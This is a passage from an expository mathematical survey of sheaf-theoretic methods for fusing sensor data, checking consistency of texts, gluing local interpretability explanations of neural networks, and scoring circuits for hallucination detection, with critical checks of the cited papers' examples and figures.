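where K is a number such that no restriction map stretches the distance between two values by more than a factor of K. To see why, take the patch U and the smaller patch V that disagree most. Fusion moves the value on V by at most D. It also moves the value on U by at most D, and so moves the restriction of that value by at most KD. The two must coincide after fusion, so they were at most D + KD apart before it.

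Suppose three thermometers in one room read 20, 21 and 23 degrees. The restriction maps leave readings unchanged, so K = 1. The assignment also needs a value for the room. Robinson (2020), in *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces*, fills such gaps with the values that minimize the consistency radius. Here that value is 21.5, which is 1.5 degrees from both 20 and 23, so the radius is 1.5.

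By the theorem, fusion must change some value by at least 1.5/2 = 0.75 degrees. The true minimum is 1.5 degrees, so the bound is correct but loose. We can get the exact figure by comparing the two extreme readings. They are 3 degrees apart, so to make them agree we have to move one of them by at least half of that. Robinson calls this second kind of measure a diameter and shows that it is always between one and two times the radius.

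Because the radius measures only the largest disagreement, one broken instrument can dominate it. If the third thermometer read 53 instead of 23, the fused temperature would be 36.5 degrees, even though the other two read about 20.

A small radius is also less reassuring than it looks. If the assignment includes a value for the whole system, like the field office's estimates, then that value defines a global section, and every other value is within c(a) of it. The nearest global section is therefore at most c(a) away. But this guarantee disappears if we only compare local values with each other. Take three contexts with the rules

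x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃, x₃ = 0.99x₁.

The values (100, 100, 100) satisfy the first two rules and miss the third by only 1. But together the rules imply x₁ = 0.99x₁, so the only global section is (0, 0, 0), and fusion has to change every value by 100. People who want to merge explanations usually face this problem because they have local explanations but no candidate for the global account.

Robinson simulated three versions of the airliner search. The first had ordinary measurement errors, the second also had one radio operator's direction off by 2 degrees, and the third added a wrong velocity. According to the paper, fusion reduced the error in the estimated crash site from 16.1 to 2.01 kilometers in the first case, from 17.3 to 8.38 in the second, and from 193 to 74.4 in the third.

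These figures do not match the coordinates printed alongside them. The coordinates give errors of about 32, 35 and 169 kilometers before fusion and 43, 66 and 515 kilometers after it, so fusion made every estimate worse. The reported errors and consistency radii all come to about 136 kilometers per degree of latitude, regardless of longitude, so the distance calculation seems to have ignored longitude. This does not affect the theorem, but it means that the simulation is not evidence that fusion improves accuracy. A consistency check cannot reveal an error in the distance calculation, because that calculation is part of the model.

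### Finding the sensors that disagree

Joslyn, Praggastis and colleagues (2019), in *A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information*, tried the method on real data. They tracked black bears in Asheville, North Carolina, over 12 sessions of two hours each. In six sessions they followed bears that wore GPS collars, and in the other six they looked for collars hidden around the city. They had four sources of data:

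- the GPS in the collar, which gives the bear's position
- the GPS in the researchers' vehicle
- a written note of the nearest landmark or road junction
- a handheld radio receiver, which gives the researchers' position as well as the direction and rough distance of the collar

Three of these locate the researchers and two locate the bear; the receiver does both. The restriction maps convert all the data into the same map coordinates. Google Maps turns the written notes into positions, and adding the direction and distance from the receiver to the researchers' position gives an estimate of the bear's position.

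Joslyn and colleagues measure disagreement within a group of readings by their spread, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For two readings this is half the distance between them. The consistency radius is then the largest spread in any group of sensors that measure the same thing. (For the three thermometers it is again 1.5, because of the pair that reads 20 and 23.)

Between the fifth and sixth minute of one session, the radius was 464.5 meters. The radius alone doesn't show which sensors disagree, so the team used the *consistency filtration*, which raises the tolerance from zero and records which groups of sensors agree at each level.

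| Tolerance, in meters | Group that becomes consistent | What the group locates |
|---|---|---|
| 9.48 | vehicle GPS and receiver | researchers |
| 15.90 | written note and receiver | researchers |
| 18.42 | vehicle GPS, written note and receiver | researchers |
| 20.35 | vehicle GPS and written note | researchers |
| 464.50 | receiver and collar | bear |

The three sensors that locate the researchers give positions at most about 41 meters apart, twice the largest spread for a pair. The receiver and the collar, however, give positions for the bear that are about 929 meters apart. Robinson proves that small changes to the readings or the restriction maps shift the filtration's tolerances only slightly, so small errors in the data could not have produced such a large jump in the filtration.

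Oddly, the three sensors in the table agree as a group before two of them agree as a pair, because the spread is an average. The thermometers show the same pattern, with a spread of 1.25 for all three but 1.5 for the two extremes.

The filtration narrows the fault to a pair of sensors but does not show which one is wrong. Just below 464.5 meters, the two largest consistent sets both contain the vehicle GPS and the written note, but one also contains the receiver and the other the collar. The collar is in its set only because it has no measurement in common with the vehicle GPS or the note, so it could not conflict with either. Joslyn and colleagues warn that the radius does not show which measurements to trust.

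Other evidence points to the receiver. The disagreement about the bear's position shrank as the researchers got closer to it, as would be expected if the receiver's estimates get worse with distance. The team also analyzed the data with a Kalman filter, a standard statistical method that tracks positions over time and estimates the error of each sensor. For this session, it estimated a typical error of 664 meters for the receiver's reading of the bear and 16 meters for the collar. These estimates depend on the assumptions that people and bears move at random and that errors follow a bell curve. The filter also put the error of the receiver's own GPS at about 3 centimeters, which is implausibly small for a handheld device, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

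### Comparing local and global fit

*Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* (Kvinge, Jefferson and colleagues, 2021) adapts the consistency radius to statistical models. The patches are subsets of a dataset, each with its own fitted model. For a subset V of a larger set U, one can get a model of V either by fitting a model to all of U and restricting it to V, or by fitting one to V alone. The *inconsistency* at U is the largest distance between these two results over all V inside U.

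Their simplest example has six researchers who have published 5, 6, 8, 7, 4 and 5 papers. The first four belong to one collaboration and the last four to another. The model of a group is its average, and restriction leaves the average unchanged. The averages are 5.83 for everyone, 6.5 and 6 for the two collaborations, and 7.5 for the two people who belong to both. The inconsistency is therefore 7.5 − 5.83 = 1.67. (The paper prints 3.67, which does not follow from its own averages.)

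Unlike the thermometer readings, the data here agree perfectly because they all come from one dataset. A high inconsistency means that a single summary fits some groups badly, even if every measurement is correct. For example, the summary that a language model retrieves names by position fits the two ends of a long list but not the middle.

Kvinge and colleagues also applied the idea to the image-recognition network ResNet50, which turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. For photographs of fruit, these numbers work well for telling the types of fruit apart but are much less useful for telling whether the stem faces the camera. To find out whether this weakness was general or came from particular fruits, the team took a given set of fruit types, chose three pictures with the stem facing the camera and three without, and averaged the network's numbers for each group. They then classified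 the remaining pictures by which average was closer, and repeated the process many times to get an average accuracy. They also removed one type of fruit at a time to see which removal helped most. Four types stood out, for reasons that were not clear: one tomato, two apples and a red pear.

The experiment is somewhat informative about the network but makes little use of sheaves. The fruit types don't overlap, so it never tests whether models of two overlapping groups agree on what they share. Removing one group at a time and remeasuring accuracy is a common technique that works without restriction maps. Kvinge and colleagues left tests on real datasets for later work.

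### Contradictions between texts

*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) proposed a way to find contradictions in large bodies of text, such as laws. A language model would judge whether small groups of claims are consistent, and a sheaf would combine these judgments to assess whether the whole text is consistent.

They tested only the first part. ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 rated each pair of claims 100 times on a scale from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent). Version 4 mostly gave sensible ratings. Version 3.5 sometimes gave 0 to the pair "The theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "The earth is flat". Its stated reason was that science supports the first claim and refutes the second, but this does not make the two claims inconsistent with each other.

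A harder test used three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two can be true together, but all three cannot (assuming that a blue sky isn't red). Both versions of ChatGPT sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair of the first and third claims, and Huntsman and colleagues took this as a sign that the method can detect the contradiction. But a flawless judge would have given all three pairs a 10 because each pair is compatible, so ratings of pairs can expose this contradiction only if the judge makes a mistake.

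The sheaf that Huntsman and colleagues outline for the second part would not have this problem, because it uses truth values instead of ratings. The local data for a claim are the combinations of true and false that satisfy it. Let f stand for "the earth is flat" and r for "the earth's sky is red". Then:

- the first claim requires f to be true
- the second requires r to be false
- the third allows every combination except f true and r false

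We can satisfy any two of these requirements but not all three, so there is no global section. The flipped triangle had the same structure.

When the claims in a text contradict each other, the natural counterpart of fusion is to find the truth values that satisfy as many claims as possible, giving more weight to the important ones. Huntsman and colleagues described this step but did not run it. It is computationally hard in general, and someone has to decide which claims to compare. Too many connections make the calculation infeasible, but with too few the sheaf provides little information. Even a perfect result would show only that the claims are consistent, and false claims can be consistent too.

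Later work has tested parts of this plan with other tools. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) gave language models sets of propositions and asked them to reconstruct a graph of which ones are consistent with each other. Models trained for reasoning did well with a single prompt. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) uses such graphs to assess whole arguments. An optimization algorithm handles the global step by accepting some propositions and rejecting others to satisfy as many links as possible. However, if the links only record whether pairs of propositions are consistent, a correct graph for the flat-earth example shows no conflict.

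*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) handles this type of conflict by looking for the largest subset of claims that are jointly coherent. Asking a language model to judge the full set at once can remove more claims than necessary, and the paper's method kept substantially more of the valid ones.

### What the method takes as given

Robinson's method works on sensors because we already know which sensors measure the same thing, how to convert one reading into the terms of another, and what it means for two readings to be close.

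If we are wrong about the overlaps, the method can join things that don't belong together. Robinson's example is an airline that keeps flights in one table and frequent-flier miles in another, and matches them by passenger name. If two passengers are called Bob, one may get the other's miles without any disagreement showing up. Matching the features of two learned dictionaries by their labels carries the same risk, because two features labeled "honesty" may respond to different things.

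The restriction maps determine which disagreements we can see. Robinson also discusses two cameras that photograph the same coins on a table. We could compare how many coins of each type appear in the area both photos cover, or just their total value. If one camera's software finds a dime where the other's finds two nickels, the counts disagree but the values match.

For sensors, the restriction maps usually come from geometry or known units. For explanations of a neural network, researchers often have to learn the translation from data, and a flexible translation can hide a real conflict. Suppose we fit a separate correction for each thermometer to the three readings. Subtracting 0, 1 and 3 degrees makes them agree at 20, but we learn nothing about the thermometers from this. To test the corrections, we would have to keep them fixed and take new readings.

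The distance is the hardest of the three to carry over. Even in the airliner search it involves an arbitrary choice, because the radius is the largest of several numbers in different units. A difference of 0.05 hours between the two recorded times looks negligible next to an error of 15 kilometers, but in seconds it is 180 and determines the radius. Where no natural distance exists, Robinson allows one that is 0 for identical values and 1 for different ones, but then the radius mostly reflects whether the data agree rather than how closely. Explanations have no standard unit either. We can't say how far "the model retrieves by position" is from "the model retrieves by content" unless we measure how often the two predict different behavior, and that depends on which inputs we test.

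## Theorems on merging explanations of a state machine

We can ask whether two explanations make the same predictions without defining a distance between them. Wang's paper on separation and gluing does this for an abstract machine that stands in for a neural network, giving theorems and counterexamples but no experiments. The results depend on what an explanation has to get right and on when two explanations count as the same.

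### Machines, judges and explanations

The machine has a set of states, a set of inputs and a set of outputs. At each step it receives an input i in its current state s, emits an output o and moves to a state t:

α(s, i) = (t, o).

Computer scientists call this a Mealy machine. Wang views a neural network this way by taking the hidden activations at one layer as the state. A step then produces the next layer's activations and the network's output.

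A *judge* is a pair of maps, j_I for inputs and j_O for outputs, that translate raw inputs and outputs into ones people can interpret. For a sentiment classifier, j_I might reduce each word to "positive" or "negative", and j_O might reduce the classifier's score to "good review" or "bad review". The researcher chooses the judge, and an explanation does not have to account for anything the judge drops.

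An *explanation* is a second machine, usually a simpler one, that uses the interpretable inputs and outputs. A map ψ labels each state of the original machine with a state of the explanation. Whenever the original goes from s to t on input i and outputs o, the explanation must go from ψ(s) to ψ(t) on input j_I(i) and output j_O(o).

An explanation with only one state is a function g from interpretable inputs to interpretable outputs. Wang counts probes as explanations of this kind. An explanation with several states could be a small automaton that researchers extract from a transformer to reproduce its behavior on a formal language.

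A patch consists of some of the machine's states, inputs and outputs. A step that begins in a patch can end outside it, so Wang uses separate lists for the states in which a step may begin and those in which it may end. The counterexample to gluing depends on this separation.

### When two explanations are the same

Local explanations agree if they are "the same" on the overlap of their patches. Wang considers four meanings of sameness, from strictest to loosest:

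| Two explanations are the same if they have | Separation | Gluing |
|---|---|---|
| the same machine and the same labels | yes | yes |
| a shared core | no | yes |
| the same predictions for all interpretable inputs | yes | no |
| the same predictions for interpretable inputs that occur in the patch | only if every patch contains all of them | not in general |

The strictest meaning has both properties, but it treats two explanations as different if one merely renames the other's states. Another meaning requires a *shared core*, a smaller machine that is contained in both explanations and is enough to explain the patch. This meaning ignores unused states but still depends on internal structure. For example, a ring of three states and a ring of six that both output 1 at every step make identical predictions, but they have no shared core because neither contains a smaller working machine.

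Wang builds the global machine by gluing the local ones together along their shared cores. Two explanations that only make the same predictions may have no parts in common, which leaves nowhere to join them. Loose criteria also let more sets of local explanations pass as compatible, including some that don't come from any global explanation.

Separation fails for shared cores because different global structures can look the same locally. Suppose a machine has two unconnected states, x and y, and outputs 1 forever from each. One explanation could label both with a single state, while another labels each with its own state, and the two states behave identically. If one patch contains only x and the other only y, both explanations reduce to the same one-state core on each patch. But they have no shared core for the whole machine, because only the second explanation keeps x and y apart.

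If two explanations count as the same when they make the same predictions, separation follows almost immediately. Every starting state lies in some patch, so explanations that make the same predictions on every patch make the same predictions everywhere. Showing that their predictions match requires comparing them for every starting state and every sequence of interpretable inputs, which is much more than a test on sample prompts covers.

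Under the loosest meaning, less thorough comparisons can miss disagreements between explanations. Wang's example is a machine with inputs a and b that outputs 0 if the previous input was a and 1 if it was b. One patch allows only a and the other only b. Two explanations can then agree on every run of a's and every run of b's but disagree about what happens when b follows a.

In the conference slides *Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems*, Wang (2026) argues for comparing predictions because interpretability is about predictions, "not wiring". Researchers who study circuits might object that they want to explain the wiring. If they used shared cores instead, their local explanations would always glue, but several global accounts might fit the same local explanations. Wang also calls the table "finicky" because small changes to the definitions change the results.

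### Four states and two explanations that do not glue

Wang's counterexample to gluing is a machine with four states and two inputs:

| State | On input a | On input b |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | output 0, stay at s₀ | output 0, go to s₂ |
| s₁ | output 1, stay at s₁ | output 1, stay at s₁ |
| s₂ | output 1, go to s₁ | output 1, go to s₁ |
| s₃ | output 1, stay at s₃ | output 1, go to s₂ |

The judge leaves the outputs unchanged but does not distinguish a from b, so an explanation records only that another step has happened. The left patch contains s₀, s₁ and s₂, and the right patch contains s₁, s₂ and s₃.

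The explanation of the left patch has a state p₀ that outputs 0 forever and a state p₁ that outputs 1 forever. It labels s₀ with p₀, and s₁ and s₂ with p₁. The explanation of the right patch has a single state that outputs 1 forever. The overlap contains s₁ and s₂, and both explanations predict 1 forever from either state, so they agree on the overlap.

A global explanation would have to predict 0 forever from s₀ and 1 forever from s₃. But input b leads from both states to s₂, so after that step the explanation would be in the state it uses to label s₂. That state would have to output both 0 forever and 1 forever, so no global explanation exists.

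The left patch is odd, though, because its explanation stays in p₀ after the step from s₀ to s₂ but labels s₂ with p₁. The definition permits this because ψ consists of two maps, one for states in which a step begins and one for states in which it ends. The label of s₂ is p₁ as a starting state and p₀ as a resulting state, a difference Wang points out in the slides. Each step passes the test on its own, but the label at the end of one step need not match the label at the start of the next.

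The explanation therefore fails on a two-step run. From s₀, the inputs b, a make the machine output 0, 1, but the explanation predicts 0, 0. The run stays inside the left patch, so the local explanation is wrong about the patch it is meant to explain. If we required one label per state, no explanation of the left patch would exist under this judge, because the inputs a, a from s₀ give 0, 0 and the inputs b, a give 0, 1, but the judge translates both input sequences into the same sequence. With no explanation of the left patch to glue, the counterexample would disappear.

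Requiring one label per state does not guarantee that local explanations can be glued together, because a run can leave the patch where it started. Suppose a machine with one input has a state x that outputs 0 and leads to y, which outputs 1 forever, and that x and y are starting states in separate patches. "0 forever" is an acceptable explanation for x, since the only step that begins in that patch outputs 0. "1 forever" is correct for y. The patches share no starting state, so the explanations cannot disagree on the overlap, but no global explanation with one label per state makes both predictions.

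We can glue local explanations together if we require each one to be right about every future output, including those after the run has left its patch. If every interpretable input stands for at least one real input, each starting state then has only one correct set of predictions. Local explanations therefore agree, and we can build the global one by using these sets of predictions as its states. However, an explanation of a patch must then be right about every part of the model that a run from the patch can reach, so it is no longer very local.

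The second example in Wang's seminar talk is closer to practice but has the same weakness. A sentiment score from 0 to 3 rises with each positive word and falls with each negative one, and the judge reports 0 and 1 as negative and 2 and 3 as positive. The scores 0, 1 and 2 form one patch, and 1, 2 and 3 form the other. According to the talk, each patch has a simple two-state explanation, but a global explanation would need at least four states. Over several steps, however, the patches also need more than two states. One positive word leaves a score of 0 negative but makes a score of 1 positive. A negative word followed by a positive one leaves 1 negative and 2 positive. A correct explanation of the lower patch must therefore distinguish all three scores.

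So the counterexample is about explanations that researchers check one step at a time, which is how they usually score a probe. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that such checks can be very misleading, although it compares a trained model with the world it should represent, whereas Wang compares an explanation with the model. In one example, players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

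Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' preferred next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the models scored between 0.05 and 0.50 out of 1 on a test of this. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the model considered least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% for the model trained on shortest paths.

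Vafa and colleagues prove that, in their setting, single-step checks would be enough if they were perfect and covered every possible history. In practice the checks cover only a sample of histories, and the results can depend on how that sample is chosen. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and let an opponent play legal moves against them. One model made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the legal moves that the model rated most likely, but in 97% when the opponent chose moves to provoke a mistake. Explanations probably also need to be tested on sequences chosen to make them fail.

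### One-state explanations and the shape of the inputs

Gluing can fail even for explanations with one state, which cannot label a state in two ways. Suppose a judge records only whether a text contains the word "bank", and a model outputs the text's topic. The rule "bank means money" might be exact on a set of financial news, and "bank means rivers" on a set of travel guides. If the sets share no texts, the rules never conflict on an overlap, but no single rule based on this judge covers both sets. Wang compares gluing failures to neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, where an explanation based on one concept works only on that concept's data.

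A *fiber* is the set of all inputs that a judge translates into the same interpretable input. Here, all texts with the word "bank" form one fiber. A one-state explanation must give the same output for every input in a fiber, so gluing works if agreement within patches guarantees agreement across the whole fiber. Wang's theorem relates this condition to the shape of the fibers.

For example, if inputs are points in a square and the judge records only the horizontal position, the fibers are vertical lines. Within each patch, the output must not change along a line. Moving up a line leads from patch to patch through their overlaps, so the output stays the same along the whole line.

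If we now remove a horizontal band from the middle of the square, every vertical line splits into a lower and an upper part. One patch can contain everything below the gap and another everything above it. If the model outputs 0 below and 1 above, each patch has an exact explanation, but no function of the horizontal position fits both. These fibers are *robustly disconnected*, meaning that each fiber has two separate parts and every input in nearby fibers lies on one side or the other of the same gap.

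Gluing still works if we remove only the center point of the square. This breaks one line but leaves its neighbors whole. Outputs change continuously, so both parts of the broken line must match the unbroken lines beside them, and therefore each other.

The theorem assumes that the model and the judge are continuous, that the space of inputs is compact (closed and bounded), and that the interpretable outputs form a connected range with at least two values. Under these assumptions, one-state explanations form a sheaf if and only if no fiber is robustly disconnected. The proof that the condition is necessary constructs a model for which gluing fails, so gluing may still work for the network we want to explain even if a fiber is robustly disconnected.

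The word "robustly" is unnecessary here. If the input space is compact, any disconnected fiber is robustly disconnected, by the argument Wang uses in the proof. The condition is then equivalent to every fiber being connected. The theorem doesn't apply to the square without its center, which is not compact, but the continuity argument above does.

Wang adds that gluing is automatic when the interpretable outputs are isolated values such as yes and no. This is true if the input space is connected, because a continuous function can't jump from yes to no. But it fails for the square with the missing band, where the model can output yes above the gap and no below it.

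When a language model's inputs are prompts, which are discrete, any judge that groups two of them together has a disconnected fiber, so the theorem does not guarantee gluing. The theorem is more useful for continuous inputs such as hidden activations, but someone would first have to determine the shape of the fibers in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Explanations that are only approximately right

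Real explanations have errors, so Wang also considers one-state explanations whose predictions may differ from the translated output by up to ε. Several patches can be *reconciled* if one such explanation works for all of them.

Suppose three patches contain one input each, and the judge translates all three into the same interpretable input. The model's outputs are pairs of numbers:

(0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, √3).

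The three points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, and an explanation has to predict one point for all three inputs. The midpoint between any two corners is at distance 1 from each, so every pair of patches can be reconciled within an error of 1. The best prediction for all three is the center of the triangle, (1, 1/√3), which is 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 from each corner. With a tolerance of 1.1, an explanation can therefore reconcile any two patches but not all three.

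If the outputs are lists of d numbers and every group of d + 1 patches can be reconciled within ε, then all the patches can be. This follows from Helly's theorem, which says that if every d + 1 of finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then all the sets do. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Wang applies the theorem to the sets of acceptable predictions for each patch, which are convex because they are intersections of balls of radius ε. For d = 1, checking pairs is enough, which is why the two extreme thermometer readings alone determined the smallest possible error.

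The number of patches we must check together therefore differs between hard and soft classification. A hard classifier outputs one of k classes. An exact explanation requires every patch to have the same class for a given interpretable input, so we only need to check pairs, because if every pair has the same class, all the patches do. A soft classifier outputs a probability for each class. These probabilities add up to 1, so they have k − 1 dimensions, and we need to check groups of k patches.

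Suppose a soft classifier with three classes outputs (1, 0, 0) in one patch, (0, 1, 0) in a second and (0, 0, 1) in a third. The best compromise for any two patches has an error of about 0.71. The best compromise for all three gives each class a probability of 1/3 and has an error of about 0.82. With a tolerance of 0.75, every pair would again pass, but the three together would fail.

Wang presents this as a testable prediction about when audits of local explanations miss global inconsistencies. The inconsistencies that pairwise checks miss are fairly small, though. By a classical bound on the smallest ball around a set of points, if every pair can be reconciled within ε, then all patches can be reconciled within

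ε√(2d/(d + 1)).

This is 1.155ε in two dimensions, as in the triangle, and less than 1.415ε in any number of dimensions. Checking only pairs is therefore enough for a researcher who can tolerate about 41% more error. A researcher who has all the outputs can also compute the smallest ball containing them directly, without checking groups.

The theorem also concerns the largest error on any input, while researchers usually report average accuracy. Because the merged explanation selects a prediction separately for each interpretable input, its predictions may jump between similar inputs, as Wang warns in the seminar talk.

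In the triangle, no single function is accurate enough everywhere. Strictly speaking, this is not a failure of gluing. In this part of the paper, an explanation makes a prediction for every interpretable input, even those that don't occur in its patch. Restricting it changes nothing, so two explanations agree only if they are the same function, and gluing is trivial. The triangle is closer to the question behind the consistency radius, which is how much error we must accept to get a single answer.

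### The parallel with quantum theory

Physicists call a similar conflict between local and global descriptions *contextuality*. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) discusses a story in which a seer has three boxes. Anyone may open any two of them, and one is always full and the other empty. No way of filling the three boxes could guarantee this, because at least two would have to be both full or both empty.

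Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, describe such cases with sheaves. Each patch is a set of measurements that experimenters can perform together, and its local data are the probabilities of the results. In one example, Alice chooses between measurements a and a′, and Bob between b and b′. Each measurement gives 0 or 1.

| Measurements | Probability that the results match |
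|---|---|
| a and b | 1 |
| a′ and b | 3/4 |
| a and b′ | 3/4 |
| a′ and b′ | 1/4 |

Each measurement gives 0 half the time, whatever the other person measures. The local data therefore agree on every overlap, a condition that physicists call no-signaling. A global section would be one probability distribution over the results of all four measurements. In that distribution a and b always match, so a′ and b′ can differ only if a′ differs from b or b′ differs from a. Each of these has probability 1/4, so a′ and b′ would differ with probability at most 1/2, but in the table they differ with probability 3/4. Abramsky and Brandenburger use this contradiction to prove Bell's theorem, which rules out a large class of theories in which particles carry predetermined results for every measurement.

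Wang calls the gluing counterexample structurally analogous to the quantum case but says that its mathematical content is entirely different. Another difference is that the local data in the quantum case are correct, and the conflict arises because nobody can perform all the measurements together. In the four-state machine we can inspect every state and run any sequence of inputs, and two steps are enough to show that one of the local explanations is wrong.

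### What the framework covers

Wang presents all this in category theory, an abstract language for mathematical structures and the maps between them, but remarks that the proofs don't need this much machinery. Only the result on gluing along shared cores needs it. The others use direct arguments, such as checking one state at a time or applying Helly's theorem. In Wang's view, the framework contributes the questions it raises, because without it nobody would have a reason to ask whether local probes glue. That seems too strong, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues worked out how to combine three local mechanisms without using sheaves.

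The paper does not yet quantify how badly gluing fails. Cohomology is the natural candidate, but its usual form requires data that can be added and subtracted, and explanations can't be. Wang suggests replacing the sets of explanations with vector spaces. If explanations may have two or more states, Wang expects H¹ to be zero for the four-state example and the failure to appear in H⁰ instead.

It is also an open question how often gluing fails in real networks. According to Wang's homepage, the work on local explanations is mostly on hold in favor of research on verifying how companies train frontier AI models.

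All the theorems concern what Wang calls *data locality*, where each explanation covers some of the states, inputs and outputs. They don't apply to explanations of different parts of the computational graph, such as two circuits in one model, or to explanations that use different features. Wang expects both cases to need other mathematical structures.

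## Scoring a circuit by the consistency of its own connections

To compare parts of one network, we can use the network itself as the graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A cellular sheaf on this graph can measure whether the activations at the two ends of each connection are consistent.

### A score from a single run

Language models often state invented facts as fluently as true ones. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (Krasnovsky, 2025) proposes a way to flag these hallucinations from inside the model, using only the run that produces the answer.

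The method starts from a circuit and records the activation a_u of every component u on the given prompt. For each connection from u to v, it also computes the derivative J_uv, which describes how a small change in u's activation would change v's. The restriction map at u is this derivative, and the one at v leaves the activation unchanged. The coboundary, which gives the disagreement on each edge, is therefore J_uv a_u − a_v. The inconsistency of the circuit is

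C = √( Σ ‖J_uv a_u − a_v‖² / Σ (‖J_uv a_u‖² + ‖a_v‖²) ),

where both sums run over all connections. C is 0 if every connection agrees, and it can't exceed √2. Doubling every activation leaves it unchanged.

Krasnovsky combines C with a measure of *effective information*, which is how much the circuit's outputs reveal about its inputs if we set the inputs at random. Suppose a circuit multiplies its inputs by a matrix J and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². If the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the effective information in bits is

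½ log₂ det(I + JJᵀ/σ²).

This is about 1.66 bits for a single weight of 3 with σ² = 1, and 0 bits for a weight of 0. Krasnovsky uses a Gaussian approximation to estimate the circuit's *causal emergence*, which roughly means that the whole carries more information than its parts separately. A trustworthy circuit should have a low C and a high information term.

Neither quantity depends on whether the answer is true. A circuit that reliably retrieves the wrong capital city may transmit as much information as one that retrieves the right one. The score can therefore detect hallucinations only if they tend to come from incoherent runs, which is an empirical claim. Krasnovsky's September 2025 preprint leaves tests on language models for later and offers only a six-node simulation. The simulation's setup makes the information term decline, so the result is not evidence for the claim. The abstract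 of the December 2025 journal version still mentions only a toy check. The score also requires a circuit that has already been identified, and different discovery methods often return different circuits for the same task.

### A correct sum with a bad score

We can test C on a circuit with no errors. Two nodes, each with value 1, feed a third through connections of weight 1. The third node adds its inputs without noise, so its value is 2. On each connection, the derivative times the source is 1 and the target is 2, so the disagreement is −1. The squared disagreements sum to 2, and the denominator is (1 + 4) + (1 + 4) = 10, so C = √0.2, or about 0.45.

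The problem is that the formula compares each input with the whole target, even though each input contributes only part of it. The table shows the results for other values.

| Two inputs | Target | C | Is the target their sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.45 | yes |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0.58 | yes |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 0.75 | yes |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Only the wrong sum gets a perfect score. This can easily happen in a real network if a third input of −1 also feeds the target but is missing from the circuit. The incomplete circuit would then look more consistent than the complete one. C also tends to grow with the number of inputs. Ten inputs of 1 that feed a target of 10 give C ≈ 0.90. Nodes in a transformer usually have many inputs, because each component reads from a running total to which all earlier components have contributed.

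*Sheaf Cohomology of Linear Predictive Coding Networks* (Seely, 2025) also compares each connection separately with the whole target, but for a different type of network. In *predictive coding*, the activations adjust until the errors in predicting each layer from its neighbors are as small as possible, rather than being computed in one pass. If a network minimizes a separate error for each connection, two inputs of 1 both pull the target toward 1, and a target of 2 leaves an error on each connection. A transformer adds its inputs, so two inputs of 1 should produce a target of 2, and the same disagreement doesn't indicate an error.

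Seely notes that classical predictive coding models combine all the predictions for a neuron before comparing them with its value. In sheaf terms, this requires a hypergraph, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. Combining the predictions would also fix the example above, because the combined prediction is 1 + 1 = 2.

Even with this repair, C would not be zero on every correct run. The derivative ignores constants, so a node that adds 5 to an input of 1 has a predicted value of 1, an actual value of 6 and an inconsistency of 0.82. A node that squares its input x has derivative 2x, so its predicted value is 2x² when its actual value is x², and C is again √0.2. The repaired score would measure constants, curvature and the inputs that the circuit leaves out. The last of these might help check whether a circuit is complete, which is a different question from whether the model is hallucinating.

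C might still be higher on false answers than on true ones for some unrelated reason, but apparently nobody has checked. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (Grant and Wang, 2026) cites the score as a proposal.

Better evidence supports the broader idea that a network's internal wiring on a particular run can reveal errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for each reasoning step of a Llama model with eight billion parameters. An attribution graph traces how tokens and internal features influence the output. They then trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as its density and number of active features.

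Given a random wrong step and a random right one, the classifier rated the wrong one more suspicious 92% of the time for arithmetic, 76% for Boolean logic and 70% for school math problems. The best of ten other methods achieved 76%, 59% and 63%. But to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would also have to flag 37% of the right ones in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks. The signs of an error differed between tasks, and Zhao and colleagues think the method takes too much computation for routine use. The classifier learned what errors look like from labeled examples, whereas Krasnovsky's formula is based on the assumption that errors look like disagreement between neighboring nodes.

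*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer from retrieved documents, where attribution graphs are more fragmented when the answer is unfaithful. *D-Score* (2026) proposes a simpler signal for detection from a single run, based on how many independent directions the hidden states at one layer occupy. It needs neither a circuit nor a sheaf, so it would be a natural baseline for future tests of Krasnovsky's score.

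### The forward pass as the only consistent completion

*Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations* (Bosca and Ghrist, 2026) puts a sheaf on an entire network instead of a selected circuit. The networks are feedforward with ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave the rest unchanged. Each node of the graph holds one intermediate quantity: the input, the weighted sums in a layer, the values after ReLU, or the output. Because a node holds the numbers for a whole layer, each edge compares a target with the combined effect of all the target's inputs, which avoids the problem with sums.

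Take a network that adds its two inputs, applies ReLU and outputs the result. Its rules are

z = x₁ + x₂, a = ReLU(z), y = a,

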